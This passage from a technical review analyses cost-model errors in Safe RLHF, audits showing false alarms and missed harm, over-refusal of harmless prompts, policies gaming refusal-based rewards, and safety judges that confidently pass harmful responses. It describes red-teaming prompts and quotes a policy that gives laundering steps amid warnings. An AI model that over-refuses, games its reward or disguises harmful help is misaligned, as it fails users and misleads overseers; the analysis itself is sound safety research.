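The ranking figures are close to the ceiling of about 79% that the annotators' disagreements imply, so a better cost model could not have improved on them much. The classification figures are harder to interpret. If the third round's test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe responses as that round's labelled pairs, a model that classified every response as safe would have been more accurate than the trained cost model, though useless for training. The test set may have had a different mix, but accuracy alone is not very informative when most responses are safe, and Dai and colleagues don't break the errors down into false alarms and misses.

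The cost model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points after the first round, even though the second cost model learned from fresh data. One plausible explanation is that training had removed the obviously harmful answers and left more borderline ones. The team had also begun to add prompts selected for defeating the previous model. Dai and colleagues do not report the first cost model's accuracy on the second round's responses, which would measure drift directly.

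In the third round, both responses were safe in 83% of pairs, up from 41% in the first round, so most of the harm rankings were between two safe answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* later identified such comparisons as a source of false alarms in this kind of cost model.

### What an error rate near 15% could do to λ

Suppose, for simplicity, that every response scores either +4 or −4 and that the cost model gets the sign wrong 15% of the time. A policy that gives only safe answers should average −4, but false alarms raise its average to −2.8.

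That error does not matter under the first round's budget of 0, because the policy is still well within budget and λ keeps falling. Under the later budget of −3, however, an entirely safe policy is 0.2 points over. If λ starts at 1 and the policy does not change, the published rule doubles λ in about 60 steps. The policy can lower its average cost by giving fewer of the answers that trigger false alarms. If refusals seldom trigger them, refusing more often will lower the average cost.

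Now suppose that 15% of the policy's responses are harmful and that the cost model misses all of them. The true average is −2.8, which is over the budget of −3, but the estimated average is −4, so λ falls when it should rise. If the cost model instead raises false alarms on 7.5% of responses and misses harm in another 7.5%, the errors cancel in the average and λ is correct, but the policy still receives the wrong cost for 15% of its responses.

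False alarms also matter more as the policy gets safer. After the third round, annotators judged 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. If a cost model errs on 14% of safe responses and 14% of harmful ones, it will flag about 16% of such a policy's output, and only about one flagged response in eight will be harmful. Most of the penalties for positive costs would then fall on safe answers. The same error rates would have a very different effect on a policy that gives harmful responses half the time, as Alpaca did on these prompts. The published figures don't show whether the cost model's error rates were equal for safe and harmful responses.

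### New prompts and new cost models

Retraining gave the team a chance to correct such errors before they accumulated. Before each round, annotators labelled responses from the latest model, usually three to six per prompt. If a blind-spot answer had spread during a round, as in the worked example, the next labels would include many examples of it, and the new cost model could learn to detect it.

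The choice of prompts helped too. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers from the current model, a practice known as *red-teaming*, and added the successful prompts to the training set. They added 464 in the second round and 636 in the third, roughly a tenth of the total each time. Some prompts asked the model to play a role, and others asked it to describe the advantages of something harmful. One asked for the ideal murder weapon. Beaver-v1 declined at the beginning and end of its answer, but in between it suggested a concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun. A cost model that relied on the wording of refusals would probably miss the harm in an answer like this, though Dai and colleagues don't give the answer's score.

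Red-teaming looks for harmful answers, so it mainly exposes misses. The team describes no similar search for safe prompts that the model wrongly refused. Each round did include about 1,500 prompts unrelated to safety, and annotators could label good answers to them as safe. But false alarms seem most likely on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process, and the procedure had no step for seeking these out.

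The changing mix of prompts also made a fixed budget easier to meet. Safety-related prompts that the model already handled well made up 7% of the total in the first round and 45% in the third, and safe answers to these prompts lower the average cost before any training. This may be one reason the later rounds used a stricter budget.

The cost model stayed fixed within each round, so retraining it could not limit over-optimisation during that round. Instead, Dai and colleagues compared models saved at different steps and chose one that was "sufficiently trained but not over-optimized", using automatic scores and human judgments on a small test set. The Beaver results depend on people choosing when to stop as well as on λ, so we can't tell from them where training would have settled on its own.

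Each round took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control, compared with 10 to 20 hours of training. The annotation cost about $70,000 in total.

The Beaver cost models were as large as the policy, so evidence about the effect of cost-model size has to come from other systems. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that over-refusals decreased as the grading model got larger, though its system had no cost constraint.

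### What the evaluations measured

| Measure | Who or what judged | Change from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Annotators | 53.08% to 2.45% |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | Annotators | +237.98 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | GPT-4 | +268.31 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | Annotators | +363.86 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | GPT-4 | +244.91 |
| Distribution of estimated costs | The team's own cost model | From an even split around zero to mostly below zero |
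| Refusal of safe prompts | Nobody | Not reported |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results of pairwise comparisons into scores on a single scale. A 238-point lead means an expected win rate of about 80%, and a 364-point lead means about 89%.

The human judgments are the strongest evidence that the method worked. As its last measure, the team trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, and this model classified 85.83% of a balanced test set correctly. Its scores for the Beavers are weaker evidence because it was trained on labels from the same annotators, and on much of the same data, as the cost models used to train the Beavers, so it would probably make some of the same errors. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) has the same problem because it still uses the unified model to judge harm, although its evaluation also includes a newer GPT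 model.

None of these measures separates justified refusals from needless ones. The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and red-teaming, and many of them should be refused. The rise in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the Beavers simply learned to refuse curtly, but it does not rule out over-refusal. In the published examples, Beaver-v3 refuses at some length, with explanations and advice, and an evaluator could reasonably find such a refusal more helpful than a poor answer.

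Wachi and colleagues found that Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 often refused ordinary questions. Asked for some cool music from the 1920s, Beaver-v2 declined on copyright grounds, while Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v3 answered. These are sample responses, not a measured refusal rate. They fit the prediction that false alarms matter more under a stricter budget, since both models had a budget of −3. But after the first round, λ also adjusted faster, and the Beaver team cut the weight on a separate loss term from 8 to 2 and then to 1. That term kept the policy close to its original instruction data, which would have favoured normal answers to normal questions. Any of these changes, or the new training data, could have caused the refusals.

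### Fixed weights and a plain classifier

Dai and colleagues also compared the adaptive λ with seven fixed weights on the estimated cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model's answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but did worse than the adaptive λ.

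In theory, fixing the weight at the value where λ settles should produce the same policy. The adaptive run may have done better because a changing λ helps in a short run, or because the best fixed weight was between 2 and 5, where the team did not test. We can learn little about cost errors from this comparison because every run used the same kind of learned cost. Fixing the weight does remove one way errors affect training, since a biased average cost can no longer move λ. To find out how much this matters, the team would have had to vary the cost model's errors as well as the weight.

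In another experiment, a plain safety classifier replaced the cost model, and its raw output served as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less. Ji and colleagues had obtained a similar result with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category. GPT-4 preferred their trained model to Alpaca for harmlessness in 64.5% of comparisons when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities, and in 59.07% when it was the average. With the cost model that used rankings, GPT-4 preferred the trained model in 82.57% of comparisons, and that model also did best on helpfulness.

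Rankings probably help because they distinguish degrees of harm. A classifier can give two harmful answers almost the same score, and training then does little to move the policy from the worse one to the better. So classification accuracy doesn't fully measure how useful a cost model is for training. Two models with the same 15% error rate could lead to different policies if one ranks the remaining answers better.

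Later researchers changed most parts of this design. Du and colleagues objected to the memory and computation needed to train three separate models. They train the policy directly on preference pairs, as does *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025) expands the labels to 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Chittepu and colleagues list other successors that replace the limit on average cost with a stricter one. But *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, still uses the original rule for λ, with the same logarithmic update and moving average of estimated cost.

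## An audit that found a cost model flagging safe answers

Dai and colleagues reported that the cost models they trained after the first round classified about 85% of test responses correctly. In October 2025, Kartik Pandit and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology published an audit that contradicts this in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (revised 2026). They found that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged at least 88% of the safe answers it scored. When people read the answers of a policy trained with the model, they found few needless refusals of harmless questions and many harmful replies to adversarial ones, even though so many false alarms would be expected to make the policy refuse far too often.

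### The thousand responses

Pandit and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from a test set of their own and had the Safe RLHF policy answer each one. They scored the answers with the Safe RLHF cost model and with a new cost model that they had trained to replace it. For the answers that each model passed as safe, they report what people thought:

| Cost model | Passed as safe | People judged safe | People judged unsafe |
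|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| New | 786 | 714 | 72 |

At least 714 of the answers were safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 86 of them. It therefore flagged at least 628 safe answers, or 69% of everything it flagged. Precision, the share of passed answers that are safe, does not reveal this because it is about 91% for both models.

The same team wrote most of the prompts, trained the rival model and supplied the human verdicts, so the audit isn't independent. It also uses an unusual labelling rule, which counts any content that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the actual user intends. An explanation of how attackers break into servers is therefore unsafe even if the user wants to defend one. In one example, a user planning a dystopian story asks how citizens could smuggle information past surveillance. The answer suggests secret codes, art with hidden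 messages and private networks, and the annotators labelled it unsafe.

This strictness can't explain the 628 false alarms, because a strict rule leaves fewer answers that count as safe and that a cost model could wrongly flag. The strictness matters more for the replacement cost model. If that model learns the rule, it will penalise answers that many people would accept, and annotators who follow the same rule won't record those penalties as errors.

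Both the old and new cost models have 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. The new one started from a chat version of Llama 2 that already had some safety training, and was trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings. The team reports 98% accuracy on held-out adversarial examples, but there were only 48 of them.

### Can rankings push a safe answer above zero?

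Pandit and colleagues trace the false alarms to how the old cost model was trained. If annotators rank k responses to a prompt, they produce k(k−1)/2 pairs but only k safety labels. When both responses in a pair are safe, the ranking term still pushes up the score of the one ranked more harmful. They argue that with enough pairs, this term outweighs the safety label and raises a safe response's score above zero.

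Their counterexample concerns a safe response with score c₂ that annotators always rank as more harmful than a very safe one, whose score stays at −0.9. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on c₂ is

$$\mathcal{L}(c_2) = -N\log\sigma(c_2+0.9) - K\log\sigma(-c_2)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(c_2)\left(1+e^{\,c_2+0.9}\right)$$

At c₂ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95. Five responses make ten pairs, so N/K is 2 and the best score is 0.12, which is on the unsafe side of zero. With four responses, N/K is 1.5 and the best score is −0.12. Five is a realistic number because Dai and colleagues usually collected three to six responses per prompt.

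The example depends on two doubtful assumptions. Training wouldn't hold the very safe response at −0.9, because its label and rankings both push its score down. If its score fell to −3, the other response would settle at about −1.1, even with five responses.

The count of labels is also wrong for this loss. In the Safe RLHF formula, each pair contributes one ranking term and a label term for each of its two responses, so a response in four pairs has its label counted four times. N/K is then 1 for any number of responses, and the equation gives c₂ = −0.45, which is safe. The ranking terms still leave the response's cost nearer to zero than its label alone would, so a small error could make it positive, but the published loss doesn't have the fault described in the counterexample.

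In its second argument, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* calculates a loss of 12.2 for a pair with correct scores, but it subtracts the two scores in the wrong order for a cost model. The correct order gives a loss of 0.44.

### What XSTest adds

Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024 to test whether a language model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 harmless prompts, including one about killing time at the airport. For contrast, it also has 200 harmful prompts, including one asking for a good place to commit a murder. Researchers normally give the prompts to a policy and count its refusals.

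Pandit and colleagues used it to test cost models as well. The Safe RLHF policy answered every prompt, and then each cost model, and people, judged whether the responses were acceptable. An acceptable response answers a harmless prompt or refuses a harmful one. The team combined the counts into one score:

$$\text{score} = 0.7\times\frac{\text{acceptable answers}}{250} + 0.3\times\frac{\text{acceptable refusals}}{200}$$

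| Judge | Acceptable answers to harmless prompts (of 250) | Acceptable refusals of harmful prompts (of 200) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 18 | 14 | 0.07 |
| New cost model | 225 | 187 | 0.91 |
| People | 221 | 179 | 0.89 |

The Safe RLHF cost model correctly classified only 7% of safe refusals as safe. In the published examples, it gave a polite refusal to discuss murder locations a cost of 0.985, where anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. A list of things to do at the airport, such as reading and people-watching, scored 0.586.

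The bottom row also measures the policy. People judged the policy's answers acceptable for 221 of the 250 harmless prompts, so it needlessly refused at most 12% of them. The replacement policy, trained with the new cost model, gave acceptable answers to 225. The original policy apparently answered nearly as many harmless questions as its replacement, even though the cost model used to train it seemed to flag 93% of these responses.

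### Keywords or a misplaced zero

The team attributes the false flags to the old cost model reacting to alarming words regardless of context. Some examples fit this explanation. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the policy replies that nobody can do it without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. This useless but harmless answer scored 0.80.

But sensitivity to keywords doesn't explain the audit's results on the original Safe RLHF test data. Pandit and colleagues scored 1,000 of its responses against the existing labels. The old cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 53.4% for flagging everything. Dai and colleagues reported about 85% on data of the same kind, which would have contained similar alarming words. If keywords were the main problem, their tests should have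 come out badly too.

Errors that all go in one direction suggest that the scores were too high overall or the cutoff was too low. The original cost model separates safe from harmful answers at a score of zero, but the audit's tables list scores between 0 and 1. Applying the logistic function σ would move the border to 0.5, but a different rescaling could have put it elsewhere. The input format could also be the cause, because a cost model learns from conversations laid out in a fixed way, and a different layout can shift every score. Either mistake would make a good cost model perform badly in the audit.

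A misplaced zero may not fully explain the errors. In the published XSTest examples, answers to three harmless prompts scored between 0.59 and 0.72, while refusals of four harmful requests scored between 0.79 and 0.985. The surveillance answer that annotators labelled unsafe scored 0.84. No cutoff would pass the murder refusal and still flag that answer. These scores seem to depend more on the subject of the prompt than on the content of the response. But the team chose the examples to illustrate the fault, so the examples don't show how common it is.

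Trying other cutoffs on the 1,000 test responses would help settle the question. If one brought accuracy back to about 85%, zero was the wrong cutoff; otherwise, the cost model can't distinguish these responses. Scores for everyday questions would also help, because keywords can't cause false alarms on answers that contain no alarming words. The published examples of such questions, including one about the signs of depression, give only the new model's scores.

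The two explanations have different consequences for training. A misplaced zero shifts all costs by the same amount, so it raises λ but doesn't directly favour refusals over answers. The same holds if the shift is larger for prompts about murder than for prompts about airports, as long as it is equal for all responses to the same prompt. Such an error could explain why a policy trained with so many apparent false alarms still answered most of the harmless XSTest prompts.

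### Harmful answers from the same policy

Pandit and colleagues also gave the Safe RLHF policy 120 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as research for a novel. The new cost model scored 98 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as unsafe, compared with 14 of the replacement policy's. This comparison is biased toward the replacement policy, which was trained against the same cost model.

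Better evidence comes from JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 adversarial prompts in ten categories of harm. Human annotators judged 86 (43%) of the Safe RLHF policy's responses unsafe, compared with 17 (8.5%) of the replacement policy's. WildGuard, a safety classifier from a different group, labeled 47% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses unsafe. So the failure is real, though the figure of 98 out of 120 may exaggerate it.

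A cost model that flagged all 534 unsafe responses in one test can still contribute to unsafe behaviour, because training depends on the differences between scores. A response can score well above the cutoff and still receive almost no extra penalty. When a user asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF policy said that this is illegal and inadvisable, then explained that the money should move through a series of accounts, and finally recommended a lawyer. The answer contains the same alarming words and many of the same warnings as a real refusal.

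Suppose the cost model scores the refusal 2.0 and this harmful answer 2.2. It wrongly flags the refusal and correctly flags the answer, but the penalty for answering instead of refusing is only 0.2λ. If the answer earns one more point of reward, λ has to exceed 5 before the refusal has the higher net score. In training, then, underestimating the difference has the same effect as failing to flag the answer. A cost model that scores words without their context can make both errors, overrating safe text on a dangerous subject and underrating the added harm of real instructions.

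A disguise that never appeared among the training prompts may also work, whatever the cost model would have made of the answer.

Other policies also have both faults. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones (r = −0.03). The Indian model Airavata refused 41% of the prompts in OR-Bench, another benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and gave harmful answers to 12% of a comparison set of toxic prompts. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The comparison shows that a high refusal rate is no evidence of safety, but it can't show where the faults came from because the models had very different training.

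### A fixed penalty in place of λ

Besides the new cost model, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a different training objective. The penalty weight λ stays fixed, at 20 in the main runs, and the penalty applies only when the average estimated cost exceeds the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[\hat c(x,y)] - d\big)$$

Training subtracts the usual KL penalty as well. Since λ never changes, it can't overshoot or oscillate.

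The "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and λ is at least R/ε, then the best policy under this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε. This is because a policy that exceeded the budget by more than ε would have a penalty greater than λε, which is at least R, so its total would be negative. A policy within the budget has no penalty, so its total is at least zero, which is better. If rewards can be as low as −R, the same proof works when λ is at least 2R/ε.

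The size of ε depends on the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a λ of 20 allows an excess of 0.05. But the training settings clip scores only at 50. If rewards reached 50, ε would be 2.5, and the theorem would not limit a cost that ranges from 0 to 1.

More importantly, ĉ in the theorem is the estimated cost, and the proof never uses true harm. In the drain-cleaner example, a fixed λ of 20 is larger than the λ that either the false alarm or the miss led to, so the fixed penalty selects the same policies. The false alarm still produces 75% refusals, and the miss still produces 25% harmful answers. In the blind-spot version with β at 0.125, the theorem holds even though true harm is still 0.90.

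Pandit and colleagues do allow for errors in the cost model when they analyze a related method, which samples several responses and returns the one with the best net score. Their bound assumes that the average squared error is small on the reference model's responses. The blind spot's average squared error is 0.001, which easily meets that assumption.

A λ of 30 put every response on the safe side of the cutoff but made many of them much less helpful, even though in theory raising λ beyond the necessary level changes nothing. The team settled on 20 by trial. One likely reason for the lost helpfulness is that the program checks the budget batch by batch. If a batch happens to be slightly over, the full weight of λ applies to its costs, including those of borderline answers.

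To separate the effects of the two changes, the team trained a policy for each combination of cost model and objective. Human annotators judged the responses to prompts from the team's own evaluation set and from JailbreakBench:

| Cost model | Penalty weight | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
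| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjusted | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The first and third rows are the most useful to compare because they use the same rule for λ and differ only in the cost model. With the new cost model, the policy gave more responses that were safe and more that were both safe and helpful. We would expect this if the old model had both flagged safe responses and missed harmful ones. If the old model had only been too strict, the policy trained with it would have been safer and less helpful than the one trained with the new model.

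The evidence is limited because the new cost model differs from the old one in its labels, starting point and scale, and a new scale changes what the budget means. These prompts also don't measure needless refusals very well. The share of responses that were safe but unhelpful rose from 4.8% to 9.7% on the team's own prompts and fell from 10% to 6.5% on JailbreakBench.

### Over-refusal when every label is correct

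Some over-refusal appears in models that were never trained against a cost model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three language models to imitate 20,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. None of the training examples refused a harmless request, but the models still refused between 21% and 34% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

They argue that this happens because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A training step on one prompt therefore also changes the response to another, by an amount that depends on how similar their gradients are. (A prompt's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the response to it.) Toxic prompts and harmless prompts that merely sound toxic had very similar gradients throughout training, so learning to refuse one kind made the model more likely to refuse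 the other.

Lu and colleagues added harmless XSTest prompts with proper answers to the training data, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still refused 26% of the XSTest prompts, down from 34%. They got better results by adding a preliminary stage that pushed apart the model's internal representations of toxic and toxic-sounding prompts. After that stage and the original fine-tuning, the model refused 7% of the XSTest prompts, and its safety score fell by only one percentage point. On OR-Bench, which the team hadn't used in training, refusals fell from 66% to 29%.

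Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, work out the direction of the effect. Take a harmless prompt and let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a proper answer. A training step of size η on harmful prompts, whose average gradient is ḡ, changes m by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\; \bar g \big\rangle$$

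Here g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients that teach the model to refuse the harmless prompt and to answer it, respectively. If ḡ points more towards g_refuse than g_answer, the step makes a refusal more likely. This happened in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals of harmful prompts tend to resemble one another, so their gradients pointed in similar directions and added up, while the gradients for harmless prompts were more scattered.

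Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned three chat models on 500 correctly labelled examples, including 100 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The models still refused 34% to 42% of the prompts in a hard subset of OR-Bench. Two of them had refused far more before this training, so part of their rate was left over from earlier safety training. The third, Gemma-7B, went from 38% to 42% despite the correct examples. Its refusals fell to 30% when the researchers removed the component shared with harmful prompts from the updates for harmless ones, and also trained the model to keep the two kinds apart internally.

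Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, so neither measured what happens under a harm budget. The mechanism should still apply to constrained RLHF, which also rewards refusals of harmful prompts and uses one set of weights. Even a perfect cost model might therefore leave some over-refusal.

### Refusal as a way to earn reward

A policy can also learn to refuse because refusing is rewarded. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer safe questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their simplest reward used stock phrases to detect refusals. On a risky prompt, a refusal scored +3 and an answer −3. On a harmless prompt, a refusal scored −1.5 and an answer +1.5.

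This reward is correct for every prompt, yet it favours caution. A policy that can't tell risky prompts from the others earns more by refusing everything when more than a third of the prompts are risky, and in the training set 36% were. A small penalty per word further favoured short refusals. In some runs the team added borderline prompts, for which refusing earned 2.0 and answering only 0.5.

A much larger model, which took no part in this training, then judged whether each response gamed the reward. Its criteria included needless refusals, short templates and generic answers that ignored the image. It flagged 42.6% of the smallest model's responses and 18.3% of the largest model's. A revised reward gave credit for words shared with a good reference answer and scored refusing a borderline prompt below answering it. The figures then fell to 25.5% and 11.9%.

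Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, regardless of the question. In the worst runs, the policy responded with that exact sentence almost every time. That is unsurprising with this reward, but the extent of the collapse depended on the training algorithm. At 2 billion parameters, the judge found gaming in about half of the responses after training with GRPO and about two thirds after training with RLOO, a similar method that compares each response with the average of the others.

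These rewards were hand-written rules, and a learned reward model would be harder to satisfy with a single sentence. Similarly, in constrained RLHF, a templated refusal of a harmless question does no harm, so the cost model should score it low, and only the reward model can discourage it. If the reward model gives high scores to polite, cautious text, the policy can learn to over-refuse even when the cost model makes no errors.

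### Telling the causes apart

When a policy refuses a harmless prompt, the most informative measurement is the cost model's score for an answer the policy could have given. A researcher can write or sample a safe, helpful answer and compare its score with the refusal's. Both must respond to the same prompt so that any shift affecting the scores of all responses on that subject cancels out.

| Cause of the refusal | Cost of a good answer, relative to the refusal | Where refusals appear | What should reduce them |
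|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Too high | On the kinds of answer that the cost model overrates | Correcting those scores |
| Shared weights | About right | On prompts that resemble harmful ones, even if absent from training | Separating the two kinds of prompt inside the model |
| Reward for safe-looking text | About right | On many subjects, in short and similar wording | A reward model that penalises empty refusals |

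A good answer with an accurate cost score can also lose to a refusal because errors on other topics have raised λ. Holding λ fixed while correcting the scores on those topics would reveal this.

Training a second policy with human labels in place of the cost model's scores would be a more direct but expensive test. Any remaining over-refusal would have to come from something other than the cost model. To detect gaming, Yao and colleagues suggest looking only at the responses whose reward rose during training. If an independent judge finds a larger share of failures among those responses than among all responses, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

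A small audit could start with the 29 harmless XSTest prompts for which people judged the Safe RLHF policy's responses unacceptable. Using the cost model to score each response alongside a good answer to the same prompt would show how many of these failures the cost model had encouraged.

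## A safety judge whose confident errors are all misses

The cost model audited in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* flagged most of the safe answers it scored. Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe, has the opposite fault. Its confident errors are harmful responses that it passes as safe. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured this fault on labelled responses, then trained language models with Jev's scores as the reward to see whether they would learn to exploit it. The training had no budget or multiplier, so only some of the results apply to constrained RLHF.

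### What the judge returns

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Jev as a model trained by reinforcement learning to give calibrated probabilities. Jev takes a prompt, a response and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns only a probability for each answer. Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm, and p is the probability it gives to "yes". They asked separately whether the response refuses.

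Jev is cheap enough to score every response in a training run. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured its fee at about 4 cents per thousand judgments, 277 times less than GPT-6's. Jev came within three points of GPT-6's accuracy on ordinary comparisons that could be judged from the text alone, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. It may therefore be a weak judge of answers whose danger depends on technical details.

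### What calibration means

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. If the judge assigns probability p to "yes" on a yes-or-no question, its confidence in its verdict is c = max(p, 1 − p). A p of 0.03 is therefore a "no" with 97% confidence.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute it by sorting N verdicts into M bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

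$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 72 right, which is 90%. It gives another 20 with 70% confidence and gets 14 right, which is 70%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 4%.

Liu and colleagues tested nine *guard models*, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. When they classified responses, their average ECE ranged from 11% to 28%, mostly because they were overconfident. More recently, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports averages of 9.5% for Llama-Guard-3 and 12.7% for Llama-Guard-4. Jev's ECE was 1.4% on WildGuardTest, a public set of responses with human harm labels. But *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found an ECE of 6.8% when Jev chose actions for software agents, so good calibration on one task may not carry over to another.

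A calibrated judge may also be unable to tell harmful responses from safe ones. About 17% of the WildGuardTest responses are harmful, so a judge that gave every response a p of 0.17 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The ICLR Blogposts article *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that decisions about individual cases depend on how well a model discriminates between them.

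### From a probability to a gate

Lee and colleagues divide Jev's verdicts into three groups using a confidence threshold τ of 0.93. A response with p of 0.07 or less passes as safe, one with p of 0.93 or more counts as harmful, and anything in between is uncertain and can go to a stronger, more expensive judge. They call this the gate. A *confident miss* is a harmful response that passes as safe and so never reaches the second judge.

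In one reward design, the gate decides which judge's score counts. In most training runs, it only measured how much harm Jev was confidently passing. The gate doesn't block any reward by itself.

The team set τ to the lowest value at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled responses were correct. This rule counts misses and false alarms together, so a judge can pass even if all its confident errors are misses.

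### Thirty misses and no false alarms

The team then scored 1,609 other responses from WildGuardTest, of which 267 were harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful ones and confidently flagged none of the safe ones. For comparison, they set the thresholds of two open guard models so that the same share of responses, 19.4%, was uncertain:

| Judge | ECE | Confident misses, 19.4% uncertain | Confident false alarms, 19.4% uncertain | Confident misses, 30% uncertain |
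|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.4% | 30 (11.2%) | 0 | 15 (5.6%) |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 4.9% | 29 (10.9%) | 4 | 20 (7.5%) |
| WildGuard | 5.6% | 33 (12.4%) | 1 | 26 (9.7%) |

Jev can have a low calibration error and still miss 11% of the harmful responses. It confidently passed at least 1,060 responses, and 30 of those were harmful. That is under 3%, roughly consistent with a p of 0.02 or 0.03. The 11% figure divides the same 30 by the total number of harmful responses, which is much smaller than 1,060.

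The mix of responses also explains part of the imbalance between misses and false alarms. Jev confidently flagged at most 237 responses. If 2.5% of its confident verdicts of each kind were wrong, we would expect roughly 30 misses and at most six false alarms. A test set with more harmful responses might have produced a few false alarms. Jev can also make false alarms in the uncertain range, where a safe response might score 0.6.

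The misses overlap with those of other judges. Llama-Guard-3 also confidently missed 15 of Jev's 30, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. WildGuard missed 16. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap in general grading tasks, where other language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about half if their errors had been independent.

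A newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses and still no confident false alarms, so the update didn't remove the weakness. Adding a sentence that called a harmful response safe or cited an authority never changed a confident verdict.

### How often other safety classifiers miss harm

Most classifiers are used without a second judge, so their published miss rates cover all their verdicts and aren't directly comparable with Jev's 11.2%. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on the final answers of reasoning models. The most balanced, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of harmful answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. Llama-Guard-3-8B, Llama-Guard-4 and WildGuard missed harm considerably more often than they flagged safe text, while the ShieldGemma models did the reverse. Three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so the benchmark may undercount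 errors that language models share.

The same classifier can err towards misses on one test and towards false alarms on another. HaloGuard 2.0 (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which was built to check responses as a model writes them, missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest and flagged 4.9% of the safe ones. On another benchmark, Aegis 2.0, it missed only 7.9% of the harmful responses but flagged 27% of the safe ones. Jev's lack of confident false alarms on WildGuardTest is therefore weak evidence about how it would score other kinds of text.

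Lenin and colleagues also found that an early version of their guard based its verdicts mostly on the prompt. They gave it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one that became harmful partway through. It flagged only the harmful one in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. A guard with this fault can still score well on ordinary test sets, because harmful responses usually follow harmful prompts. It would be of little use in training, which depends on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

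### The price of a higher threshold

Raising τ to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses to five of the 267 harmful responses (1.9%), but it also made 63% of all responses uncertain. How much of a drawback this is depends on what the training program does with uncertain responses.

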